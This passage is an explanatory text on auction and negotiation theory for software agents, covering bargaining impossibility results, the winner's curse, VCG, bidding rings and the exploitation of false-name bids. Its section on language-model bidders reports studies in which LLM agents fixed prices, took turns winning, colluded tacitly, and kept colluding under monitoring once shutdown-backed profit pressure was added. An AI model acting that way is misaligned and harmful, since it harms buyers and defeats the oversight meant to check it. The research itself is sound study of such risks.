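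These results depend on a shared map and on agreements that each side can verify. They do not help the warehouse firms, whose private information is how much a contract is worth to them. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein study a similar problem, using the example of two cars at an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how much getting through first is worth to the other driver. The agents declare these values before they bargain. The paper compares a strict mechanism, which is more stable, with a tolerant one, which is more efficient, much like the two versions of the Zeuthen strategy.

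### What no bargaining rule can do

Vickrey showed in 1961 that no protocol can get traders to report their values honestly and still reach every worthwhile deal if honesty has to be a dominant strategy and nobody outside pays a subsidy. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet later got around this by requiring honesty only in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, but some traders could then expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that even under this weaker requirement, a protocol generally cannot reach every worthwhile deal between one buyer and one seller unless someone outside pays a subsidy or one of the traders expects to lose.

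Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns one item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own value for the item and has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so it is uncertain in advance whether a sale is worthwhile. Both sides are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure without an outside subsidy can then meet all three of these conditions: honest reporting is an equilibrium, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more. By the revelation principle, the proof covers any equilibrium of any bargaining game, however many rounds it has.

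Suppose the university lab owns an hour on the cluster, the film studio wants to buy it, and each one's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. One way to get both to report their values honestly is to apply Vickrey's idea to each side. The buyer pays the lowest value at which it would still have got the hour, which is the seller's value. The seller receives the highest value at which it would still have sold, which is the buyer's value. If the lab's value is $30 and the studio's is $80, the studio pays $30, the lab receives $80, and a third party has to supply the other $50, which is exactly the gain from the trade. Counting negotiations that end without a sale, the gain and the subsidy each average $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme can do this with a smaller subsidy.

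Without a subsidy, the best any rule can do in this case is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the lab's value is $40 and the studio's is $70, the lab asks for $51.67, the studio offers $55, and they trade at $53.33. If the studio's value is $60, it offers only $48.33, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of $20.

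Under this rule the two sides trade 28% of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 50% of the time. The missed sales are the ones with small gains, so the average gain is still $14.06, about 84% of what full efficiency would bring.

If the lab and the studio first report their values and then bargain over the price by Zeuthen's rules, the product of their reported gains is highest at the midpoint between the two reports. They are therefore playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Owners who understand the game will program their agents to misreport by the same formulas, and the agents will miss the same sales. In this case, no other voluntary and unsubsidised procedure would do better on average.

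The theorem does not apply to Zeuthen bargaining when both sides know both values. The lab and the studio would then trade at $50 if their values were $40 and $60. It also does not apply when a gain from trade is certain. If the seller's value were always below $40 and the buyer's always above $60, both would accept a fixed price of $50 without reporting their values. This may be why honest lotteries are possible in task-oriented domains, since agents in a subadditive domain know in advance that pooling their jobs cannot take more work than doing them separately.

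The impossibility result also depends on values being able to fall anywhere in their range. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. If the values in between have even a small probability, full efficiency becomes impossible again.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* also reviews research in which the inefficiency fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows. With several assets, the outcome depends on who owns what. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, traces the problem to the kind of trader that gains least from taking part. If one side owns several identical assets, that trader is the seller with the highest value, as in the original theorem. If the assets differ but can substitute for one another, that trader may be a seller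 with a lower value, and getting everyone to take part costs less.

### More than two parties

Some deals need three agents. Suppose three firms each hold an hour on the cluster, arranged in a circle so that each holds its second choice, its left-hand neighbour holds its first choice, and its right-hand neighbour holds its last. No two firms would agree to swap, because one of them would get its last choice. If each firm passes its hour to its right-hand neighbour, all three get their first choice. Endriss uses this kind of case to argue for negotiation among groups, and then asks what would count as a concession to a group.

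With two agents, a concession is an offer that the other side likes better than the previous one, but with three, a new offer may be better for one opponent and worse for the other. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession for this setting, each of which gives a different protocol.

| Concession | The new offer must | Talks always end | Somebody can always concede | Opponents can check it |
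|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every opponent | yes | no | yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one | no | yes | if they share what they know |
| Pareto | be worse for none and better for at least one | yes | no | if they share what they know |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the opponents' utilities | yes | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest of their utilities | yes | no | no |
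| Nash | raise the product of their utilities | yes | only if every deal is worth something to everyone | no |
| Egocentric | be worse for the agent making it | yes | yes | no |

Under the weak definition of a concession, an agent can switch back and forth between two offers forever, pleasing one opponent and then the other. The Pareto definition prevents this, but agents can get stuck. Suppose there are three deals, x, y and z, worth (2, 1, 3), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2) to firms 1, 2 and 3. Firm 1 proposes x, firm 2 proposes y and firm 3 proposes z. One firm objects to each proposal because it prefers its own. Any change of offer by firm 1 makes firm 3 worse off, any change by firm 2 makes firm 1 worse off, and any change by firm 3 makes firm 2 worse off, so nobody can make a Pareto concession.

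The utilitarian and egocentric definitions avoid both problems, but opponents can't tell whether a concession meets either one. Checking a utilitarian concession requires knowing every agent's utilities, and only the agent making an egocentric concession knows whether it lowers its own utility. Endriss considers deadlock more serious than endless talks, because designers can fix endless talks by tightening the definition of a concession, whereas fixing deadlock requires loosening it. Wooldridge and colleagues, who require a concession to be both utilitarian and Pareto, let stuck agents go back on earlier offers. Endriss objects that such talks are arguably no longer monotonic.

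Zeuthen's rule for choosing who concedes is also hard to extend to more than two agents. The natural extension defines an agent's Z as the share of its own offer's utility that it would lose by accepting the worst of its opponents' offers. Suppose three agents propose deals worth (10, 9, 9), (8, 10, 5) and (8, 5, 10). Agent 1 has the lowest Z, 0.2 against 0.5 for the others, so it should concede. Yet its offer has the highest product of utilities, 810 against 400 for each of the others, and Endriss points out that no concession by agent 1 would lower an opponent's Z or raise its own. The obvious solution is for agents 2 and 3 to give up one unit each and accept agent 1's offer, but the rule does not require them to.

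Endriss also tries asking the agent whose proposal has the lowest product of utilities to concede, but the talks can then end too early. If agents 1, 2 and 3 propose deals worth (5, 3, 3), (4, 2, 10) and (4, 10, 2), everybody accepts the first, since it gives agents 2 and 3 more than their own proposals do. Its product is 45, while the others' are 80. He calls this example somewhat unrealistic, because agents 2 and 3 have not proposed the deals they like best.

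The one-step protocol extends to any number of agents without these difficulties. Each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the highest product of utilities wins, with ties broken at random. Endriss notes that the protocol remains stable and efficient, though whoever applies the rule must know every agent's utility for every proposal.

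## Truthful bidding when values are uncertain or items are linked

The Vickrey auction, unlike Zeuthen bargaining, gives an agent no reason to misstate its value, but only when the assumptions of the proof hold. Truthful bidding may not be the best strategy if the agent's value is not private, if the agent does not know its value, if several linked items are for sale, or if the agent does not measure money and the prize in the same units.

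### When rivals know something about the item's worth

Suppose the cluster hour has a common value because the three agents want it only to resell next week, at a price nobody knows yet. Each agent's estimate of that price may be up to $20 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The lab estimates $50, the studio $60 and the forecaster $70, and the hour will resell for $60.

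Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of three is $10 too high on average, and the agent that holds it tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) reports that petroleum engineers blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

A second-price rule does not remove the winner's curse. If all three agents bid their estimates in a Vickrey auction, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which equals the true value on average, so the winner only breaks even on average. With nine agents, the second-highest estimate is $12 too high on average, and the winner loses that much on average.

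In the equilibrium that Milgrom and Weber derive for the Vickrey auction, an agent bids what the hour would be worth on average if its strongest rival had exactly the same estimate. It plans for a tie because a small change in its bid matters only when the highest rival bid is about equal to it. Two agents that tie for the highest of three estimates have probably both guessed too high, by $6.67 on average if they had no idea beforehand what the resale price might be. Each agent therefore bids $6.67 below its estimate. With nine agents, each bids $15.56 below. An agent now has no dominant strategy and, as in a first-price auction, has to know how many rivals it has and how wrong their estimates can be.

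An English auction gives the agents more information. In the clock version with announced exits, the lab leaves at $50, which lets the others work out its estimate. The studio then stays until the price reaches $55, halfway between its own estimate and the lab's. The forecaster would stay until $60, so it wins and pays $55.

| Format | What an agent with estimate x does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or first-price | bids x − $20 | $50.00 |
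| Vickrey | bids x − $6.67 | $53.33 |
| English, exits announced | stays until x or, after the first exit, until halfway between x and the leaver's estimate | $55.00 |

With these rules, the three prices are also the averages over many auctions of an hour that resells for $60. They follow the general ranking that Milgrom and Weber prove. The English auction earns the seller at least as much on average as the Vickrey auction, which earns at least as much as the Dutch and first-price auctions. In the English auction, the agents learn from one another's exits, which weakens the winner's curse and lets them bid higher. In the Vickrey auction, the price depends on a rival's estimate, which tends to be high when the winner's own is high, whereas the winner of a first-price auction pays an amount that depends only on its own estimate.

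The ranking covers auctions that mix private and common values, as most real auctions do according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. It requires that the bidders are alike and risk-neutral, and that a high estimate by one agent makes high estimates by the others more likely. If bidders are risk-averse, a first-price auction may earn more or less than a Vickrey auction. With only two bidders, the English and Vickrey auctions are equivalent, because the first exit ends the sale. The English auction also loses its advantage over the Vickrey auction if the operator hides the exits.

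Milgrom and Weber also find that the seller does best by publishing everything it knows. If the operator has its own forecast of the resale price, announcing it raises the average auction price in all of these formats. Announcing only good forecasts works no better, because bidders who know the policy will take silence as bad news.

Exclusive information matters more to bidders than accurate information. In a first-price auction of a common-value item, two agents with the same estimate both earn nothing on average, while a third with a less accurate but independent estimate can make a profit. Owners whose agents all buy their estimates from one data provider can therefore expect to earn little.

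### When finding out a value costs something

Suppose the hour is again for the agents' own use, but the studio does not know whether its software will run on the cluster. The hour is worth $100 if the software runs and nothing if it doesn't. The odds are even, and a test costs $20. The studio can skip the test and bid its average value of $50, or run the test and then bid $100 or zero depending on the result.

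| Highest rival bid | Average gain without the test | Average gain with the test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | $25 |
| $30 | $20 | $15 |
| $50 | $0 | $5 |
| $70 | $0 | −$5 |

The $20 test is worth buying only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $60. If that bid is $10, the test would save the studio $10 half the time, or $5 on average. If it is $50, the studio would break even on average without the test, while testing gives it an even chance of a $50 gain, worth $25 on average. If it is $70, testing gives an even chance of a $30 gain, worth only $15 on average.

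Once the studio has decided whether to run the test, its best bid is still its true value if it ran the test, or its average value if it didn't. But it cannot make that decision well without guessing its rivals' bids, so its overall plan is not a dominant strategy. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists this among the auction's limitations for software agents. Sandholm first presented the argument in 1996.

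Sandholm also finds that risk-averse agents may bid untruthfully when they are unsure of their values. Suppose the studio owns $100 and its utility is the square root of its total wealth. If it skips the test and wins at $43.75, it ends up with either $56.25 or $156.25, whose square roots are 7.5 and 12.5. These average 10, the same utility as keeping the $100, so it should bid $43.75 instead of $50. Agents in a Vickrey auction can ignore their attitudes to risk only when they know their values.

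Some agents cannot even assign probabilities to their possible values. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) studies Vickrey's rules for selling several identical goods to such bidders. The mechanism then has no dominant strategies, and the paper proves that every mechanism that does have them is inadequate. It also proves that, as long as no bidder uses a strategy that another one clearly beats, the Vickrey mechanism's worst-case total value is still very good and essentially the best possible.

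In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm consider agents that must compute their values, such as a courier firm's agent that keeps searching for a cheaper route and can stop at any time with the best one so far. They show that an agent may choose to use some of its computing on a rival's problem instead of its own. Suppose the studio's only rival is as likely to bid $10 as $50. Never testing earns the studio $20 on average, and always testing earns $15. If the studio first works out the rival's value, it can test only when the rival will bid $50, which earns $22.50 on average. It should therefore pay up to $2.50 for that information.

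When agents must pay for computing, all four auction formats can have equilibria in which agents compute their rivals' values. Even in an English auction, an agent may want to know whether its rival's value is high before paying to compute its own. If computing is free but has to stop at a deadline, agents in English and Vickrey auctions compute only their own values.

Larson and Sandholm, in *Miscomputing Ratio*, then ask how much bidders lose when each decides for itself what to compute. Suppose computing is free until a deadline and would show that the hour is worth $90 to the forecaster and $89 to the studio. Both compute, the forecaster wins and pays $89, and the bidders gain $1 between them. A central controller maximizing the bidders' total gain would let only the forecaster compute. The studio would then bid nothing, and the forecaster would gain the full $90. The ratio between the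 two gains, here 90 to 1, grows without limit as the two values get closer.

A charge of 50 cents for computing would solve the problem. The studio knows how its own and the forecaster's computations will turn out, so it would not pay to compute a losing bid. Larson and Sandholm conclude that designers may prefer charges to deadlines. But the $89 that the bidders save comes from the operator, and when Larson and Sandholm also count the operator's revenue, free computing with a deadline is already optimal. The charge must also be smaller than the gap between the two values. At $2, there is another equilibrium in which only the studio computes, and the hour goes to the agent that values it less.

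An ascending price helps agents decide whether finding out a value is worth the cost. In a clock auction, the studio can stay in untested while the price is below $40. If the forecaster leaves before then, the studio saves $20. Above $40, it still has to guess, but it knows more than it would in a sealed-bid auction. *Optimal Auction Design for Agents with Hard Valuation Problems* (Parkes 2000) gives the example of an agent that bids for a flight up to a safe lower limit set by its user, and only then asks the user to think harder about what the flight is worth.

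Parkes simulated auctions in which each agent at first knew only that an item was worth between 0 and 10 to it, and could narrow that range by thinking further, one step at a time and at a cost. He compared an ascending auction, a Vickrey auction and a fixed price that the seller offered to one agent after another. In his main setting, the ascending auction performed best with fewer than about 70 agents, and the fixed price performed best with more. The Vickrey auction did worse than the fixed price with more than about 10 agents, even though Parkes had given its bidders information about their rivals' likely bids. One weakness of the ascending auction is that every agent would rather wait for a rival to take the next step of thinking. In equilibrium, the agents that are not winning decide at random whether to think when the auction is about to close.

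Submitting a bid can also have a cost. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) describes two bidders, one with a value between 0 and 10 and the other with a value between 5 and 10. If the first bidder's value is below 5, it cannot win against an honest rival, so it does equally well by bidding honestly or not bidding. If bidding has any cost, it does better by not bidding. The seller earns 4.58 on average if the first bidder always bids, but only 3.33 if that bidder stays out whenever it is sure to lose.

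### Linked items sold one at a time

A shop wants one parcel taken to a village and another brought back. It first auctions the outward job and then the return job, each time paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. Two courier firms have these costs:

| | Outward job alone | Return job alone | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| Firm 2 | $30 | $35 | $65 |

If both firms truthfully bid what each job would cost on its own, the result is inefficient because firm 2 wins both auctions and spends $65 on work that firm 1 could do for $50.

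Firm 1 can do better by looking ahead. If it wins the outward job, the return job adds only $10 to its costs, so it would win the second auction, receive firm 2's bid of $35 and gain $25. If firm 2 wins the outward job, firm 1 gains nothing in the second auction. Winning the first auction is therefore worth an extra $25 to firm 1, so it should bid $15 for a job that costs it $40. By the same reasoning, firm 2 should bid $25, because it would gain $5 in the second auction if it won the first. Firm 1 wins the outward job for $25 and the return job for $35, and gains $10 overall.

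The outcome is now efficient, but firm 1's bid was far from its true cost and depended on predicting firm 2's next bid. Sandholm identifies inefficiency and lying as limitations of auctioning interrelated items in sequence.

If firm 2 has a van in the village and asks only $5 for the return job, firm 1 is left with an outward job that costs it $40 and pays $25. This is the exposure problem, in which an agent must commit to one item before it knows whether it will get the others that make it worthwhile. Firm 1 would lose $15 if it won only the outward job and gain $10 if it won both, so it should take the risk only if its chance of winning the return job is above 60%.

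*Designing bidding strategies in sequential auctions for risk averse agents* (Robu and La Poutré) shows how much this threshold depends on an agent's attitude to risk. In its example, an agent loses $5 if it gets only the first of two items and gains $10 if it gets both. A risk-neutral agent should go ahead if its chance of completing the pair is above 33%, while a strongly risk-averse one needs 78%.

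Bidders must also look ahead when the items are substitutes. Rothkopf gives the example of Alice, who mixes concrete and needs one ton of sand before Wednesday, which she values at $1,000. A seller holds one Vickrey auction for a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Alice is confident of buying on Tuesday for $600, she should bid no more than $600 on Monday, so the sequence is not strategy-proof even though each auction is on its own.

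An auction may also be linked to later negotiations. Rothkopf imagines a contractor that wins a public project with an honest bid of $100 million and is paid the second-lowest bid, $150 million. If the bids are public, the banks, subcontractors and unions it still has to negotiate with know that it has $50 million to spare, so it would have been better off bidding higher. Rothkopf and colleagues had shown earlier that bidders who expect this raise their bids enough, on average, to recover what the third parties take, so the buyer ends up paying for it.

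### Selling everything at once: the VCG mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids the exposure problem by letting agents bid on combinations of items in a single sealed-bid auction. Each agent reports what every combination is worth to it. The operator then chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and agent n pays

pₙ = (the most the other agents could get in total if n were absent) − (what the other agents get in the chosen allocation).

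With one item, this is the second-price rule, because the others could get the second-highest value without the winner and get nothing with it.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here for much the same reason as in the Vickrey auction. After the payment, an agent's gain is its own value plus the others' reported values in the chosen allocation, minus an amount that its report cannot affect. The agent therefore wants the operator to choose the allocation that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values, which the operator does if the agent reports truthfully.

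In the example of the two courier firms, the shop pays the bidders. Without firm 1, the two jobs would cost $65, so the shop pays firm 1 $65 for both. Firm 1 gains $15 and does not have to predict what firm 2 will do.

However, the mechanism can leave a seller with nothing. Suppose the operator has two hours to sell. The lab needs both hours for its job, which is worth $20. The studio and the forecaster each need only one hour and value it at $20. The efficient allocation gives one hour each to the studio and the forecaster, for a total value of $40. The other bidders get a total value of $20 whether or not the studio takes part, so the studio pays nothing. The same is true of the forecaster. The operator therefore earns nothing, even though the lab offered $20 for both hours.

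Ausubel and Milgrom tell this story with two spectrum licences and bids of $2 billion, and consider the defect decisive against the VCG mechanism in most practical applications. If the operator had sold the two hours as one lot, it would have had three bidders willing to pay $20. If the forecaster had stayed away, the operator would have earned $20 instead of nothing, so an extra bidder can lower its revenue. Rothkopf adds that such a result is unstable. The lab could offer the operator $10 to ignore the other bids, and both would be better off. (The same flaw invites one bidder to pose as several, which the next section covers.)

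The flaw depends on the lab's all-or-nothing job. If the lab valued either hour alone at $10 and both at $20, the studio and the forecaster would each pay $10, and the operator would earn $20. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems never occur if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, but they can occur if even one bidder does not.

They also prove that revenue equivalence carries over to sales of several items if the agents' values are independent and losers neither pay nor receive anything, so switching to another efficient auction does not raise the seller's average revenue. A seller that wants more revenue must accept that the items will sometimes be allocated inefficiently.

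Computation is another obstacle. With n items, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to value, which is 1,023 for 10 hours and more than a million for 20. If each value takes work to find, the earlier problem of valuation effort applies to every combination. Choosing the winners is also NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The operator has to solve that problem once for the allocation and again for each winner's payment.

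A shortcut for choosing the winners can remove the incentive to bid truthfully, as Rothkopf points out. Suppose the lab now values the pair of hours at $25, and the operator saves time by accepting the largest bid first, then the next largest that still fits. If everyone is honest, the lab gets both hours and the studio gets nothing. If the studio claims a value of $30, the operator accepts its bid first and then the forecaster's. When the operator uses the same shortcut to calculate the payment, the others get $25 of value without the studio and $20 with it, so the studio pays $5 for an hour it values at $20. The proof of truthfulness assumes that the operator always finds the best allocation.

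Combination bidding works in practice under pricing rules other than VCG. Ausubel and Milgrom mention its use for school milk contracts in Chile and bus routes in London. Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that, as far as he knew, nobody had used the general VCG mechanism in real commerce.

When the agents all work for one owner, incentives do not matter, and the only concern is how much communication and computing the auction needs. For that case, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues propose a compromise in *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*, in which each round assigns several tasks instead of one. If the number of tasks per round is fixed, each agent submits a constant number of bids, and the time needed to pick the winners grows linearly with the number of agents.

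### Bidding with credits

A firm that shares a cluster among its own departments may give each department's agent credits to bid with instead of charging real money. Suppose the lab's agent has 100 credits, the studio's has 80 and the forecaster's has 60. The credits can be used only in a single Vickrey auction and expire afterwards. The hour is still worth $40, $65 and $90 to them.

An unspent credit is now worth nothing, so an agent's utility is the value of the hour if it wins and zero if it loses, whatever price it pays. Since a higher bid can only improve its chance of winning, each agent's dominant strategy is to bid its whole budget. The lab gets the hour for 80 credits, even though the forecaster values it more than twice as much. The operator can learn each agent's budget from the bids, but not how much the agent values the hour. Changing the format does not help, because every agent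 would stay in an English auction until its credits ran out and would bid all of them in a first-price auction.

The second-price rule works by making the winner give up something it cares about. If the agents could exchange leftover credits for dollars at a fixed rate, each would again have a reason to bid its true value, as long as it had enough credits to do so.

A limit on real money causes a milder version of the same problem. Rothkopf advised a bidder that valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not tell that it valued the licence more highly. Rothkopf also cites a proof that truthful bidding fails in VCG auctions when bidders have budget limits.

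Credits that carry over to later auctions have value because they can buy something else, but how much value depends on future prices. Suppose the lab has 100 credits for two days, and an hour is worth $40 to it today and $90 tomorrow. If its strongest rival will bid 70 credits tomorrow, the lab needs more than 70 left, so it should bid just under 30 today. If the rival will bid only 30 tomorrow, the lab can bid just under 70 today. Today's hour is worth $40 to the lab in both cases, but its best bid more than doubles. Designers of currencies for AI agents therefore have to decide what a credit can buy and how long it lasts before they can infer anything about values from bids in a Vickrey auction.

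## Truthful bidding when bidders collude or the auctioneer cheats

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a Vickrey auction also assumes that rival agents bid independently and that the auctioneer is honest. In practice, bidders may agree in advance who should win, one agent may bid under several names, and the auctioneer may make up a bid.

### Bidding rings

The cluster hour is again worth $90 to the forecaster, $65 to the studio and $40 to the lab. With honest bids in a Vickrey auction, the forecaster pays $65. But the three agents could form a bidding ring, a group that agrees not to compete, and let only the forecaster bid. Without a reserve price, the forecaster then gets the hour for free and can split the $65 saving with the others.

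The studio could break the agreement, but to win it would have to outbid the forecaster's $90, and it would then pay $90 for an hour worth $65 to it. An English auction protects the ring in the same way, because the forecaster can stay in until the price reaches $90.

In a first-price auction, the forecaster benefits from the ring only if it bids low. If it bids $1, the studio can bid $2 and gain $63. In a Dutch auction, the forecaster has to wait until the price is almost zero, and the studio can accept at $2, which ends the sale before the forecaster can respond. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, concluded that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in first-price sealed auctions. He suggested that this may help explain why sellers use this sealed format so often.

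*Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (Von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) shows that the bidder a ring chooses to win a Vickrey auction does not need to have the highest value. If the ring picks the studio, the studio can bid $1,000. The high bid costs the studio nothing as long as the others stay away, and the forecaster would have to pay $1,000 to take the hour from it.

A ring that wants its highest-value member to win must find out which member that is, but members may lie about their values. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) describes a payment scheme that solves this problem. Suppose the forecaster and the studio form a ring, the lab stays outside, and values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Both members report their values to an organiser before the auction. Only the member with the higher report bids in the auction, and that member pays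 the organiser the gain the other could have expected as the ring's only bidder. If the other member's value is $65, the payment is $21.13. The organiser also pays each member $4.17, which lets it break even on average.

The forecaster then buys the hour for $40, the lab's bid. After the ring's payments, the forecaster gains $33.04 instead of the $25 it would have gained without the ring, the studio gains $4.17 instead of nothing, and the operator receives $40 instead of $65. The ring in effect holds its own small Vickrey auction, in which a member's report determines whether it represents the ring but not how much it pays to do so. Neither member therefore has a reason to misreport its value.

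This scheme works in a second-price auction even if the organiser cannot control the members' bids. Marshall and Marx find that a ring in a first-price auction can suppress all competition among its members only if it controls their bids. *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions* (Lopomo, Marx and Sun, 2011) reports that a ring without that control gains nothing in simple cases.

Software agents may find such control easier to arrange than people do. Firms that use the same bidding service already let someone else place their bids. A member could still cheat by bidding through an agent the ring does not know about. Marshall and Marx find that this lowers a ring's profits in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

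Robinson's argument shows that a cheat gains nothing in an English auction, but it may also lose nothing. If the studio stays in until the price reaches $65, its gain is still zero, but the forecaster has to pay $65. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, point out that the English auction therefore also has many equilibria in which the ring breaks up. They tested which kind of equilibrium occurs in groups of three people who knew one another's values and had a non-binding agreement that only the member with the highest value would bid. More rings stayed together in the English auction than in the first-price auction, where the seller earned more.

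Earlier experiments had found little difference between the formats. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that some experiments' rules forced ring members to keep their agreement.

A ring does not change the best bid for an agent outside it. If the studio and the lab collude, the forecaster should still bid $90, and it still pays $65, because the ring withdraws only the lab's bid. When a ring lowers the price, the operator bears the loss, but it can limit that loss by setting a reserve price. With a reserve of $50, even a ring of all three agents pays $50.

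### Low bids without an agreement

Simple learning algorithms produce the opposite pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two programs bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to both, using bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each possible bid will earn. Each program usually made the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the results. Over 1,000 runs, the average price was 0.95, the highest possible bid, under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

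The programs did not communicate or remember earlier auctions, so they could not punish each other for raising a bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low prices to the way the programs return to low bids after experimenting. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one then randomly tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing and tries other bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, less than its estimated payoff from bidding 0.30, so both drift back down. Under second-price rules, the higher bidder pays its rival's bid regardless of its own, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

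Repeated-game theory did not predict this, since it suggests that bidders who see only who won should find it easier to take turns winning under second-price rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether the dominant strategy in second-price auctions was the cause. They ran auctions in which the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, so that no strategy was dominant, and the programs still bid competitively when the price was close to the second-highest bid. Adding a third bidder to the first-price auction raised revenue, but not to the competitive level.

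Bids rose close to the competitive level when the programs were told the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a program can calculate what each of its possible bids would have earned. Once the rival has moved to 0.35, the program can see that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to go back. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules.

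A first-price auction can have low revenue even when bidders are not colluding. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* shows that first-price auctions earn less when bidders maximise their return on investment instead of their profit. An operator that suspects collusion therefore has reason to choose first-price rules, while one that faces simple learning programs should either use second-price rules or publish the lowest winning bid.

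### Language-model bidders

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won may not be enough to keep bids competitive when the bidders are language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a March 2024 experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in 300 first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. After each auction, they learned the lowest bid that would have won. Agents whose prompts included a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments often bid well below the item's value, and each earned 11.5% of that value per auction on average. Agents whose prompts instead included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win offered almost the full value and earned 0.6%.

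The researchers' main experiments were about setting prices rather than bidding. In February 2026 they repeated one of them with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Its prices averaged 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied how communication and pressure from above affect collusion. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In most versions, the sellers could message one another. Under oversight, a monitoring agent read the messages, and the prompt included a threat to revoke colluders' trading licences. Under profit pressure, a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down agents that did not keep their margins healthy.

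| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and profit pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and profit pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Oversight alone lowered prices, but it had almost no effect once the agents were under profit pressure. Messages raised prices without raising profits, although profits varied widely between runs. Each lot cost the sellers $80, so where prices rose and profits fell, they must have sold fewer lots. The cartel did poorly by the usual standard of profit, but buyers were still worse off.

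An experiment described in a forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, gave three buyers and three sellers an optional chat channel and told them only to maximise profit. Agents on every model tested used the channel to fix prices, and some took turns winning. A separate model scored how illegal their conduct looked. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores show that the agents proposed illegal agreements, but they are weak evidence of how much the agreements raised prices.

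Language models can also collude without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, several models bid in repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform posted payouts and the agents chose when to accept. With few bidders, the agents waited and got better payouts than competition would have given them, but with more bidders they became competitive again. The study concludes that changing the market's structure does more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities.

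Differences between the agents also affect collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which studies pricing rather than auctions, compares pairs of agents that care about long-run profit with pairs that differ. Two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22% above the competitive level, and two running on a more recent closed-source model kept them 57% above it. Prices generally fell when the agents differed, but when one ran on a larger version of the same model, the smaller agent sometimes followed its lead and prices stayed high.

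*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices don't prove collusion. In a cartel, an agent that undercuts the others must expect them to cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable, and researchers can only find out whether they would by testing it. If agents instead keep prices high because they misunderstand the market, the remedy is different. Low bids don't prove collusion either. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their values in second-price auctions with no bidding ring.

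### One agent, several names

Even losing bidders can exploit a weakness in the VCG mechanism, as Ausubel and Milgrom show. Suppose the operator is selling two hours. The lab needs both and values the pair at $20, while the studio and the forecaster each want one hour and value it at $5. If everyone bids truthfully, the lab wins and pays $10.

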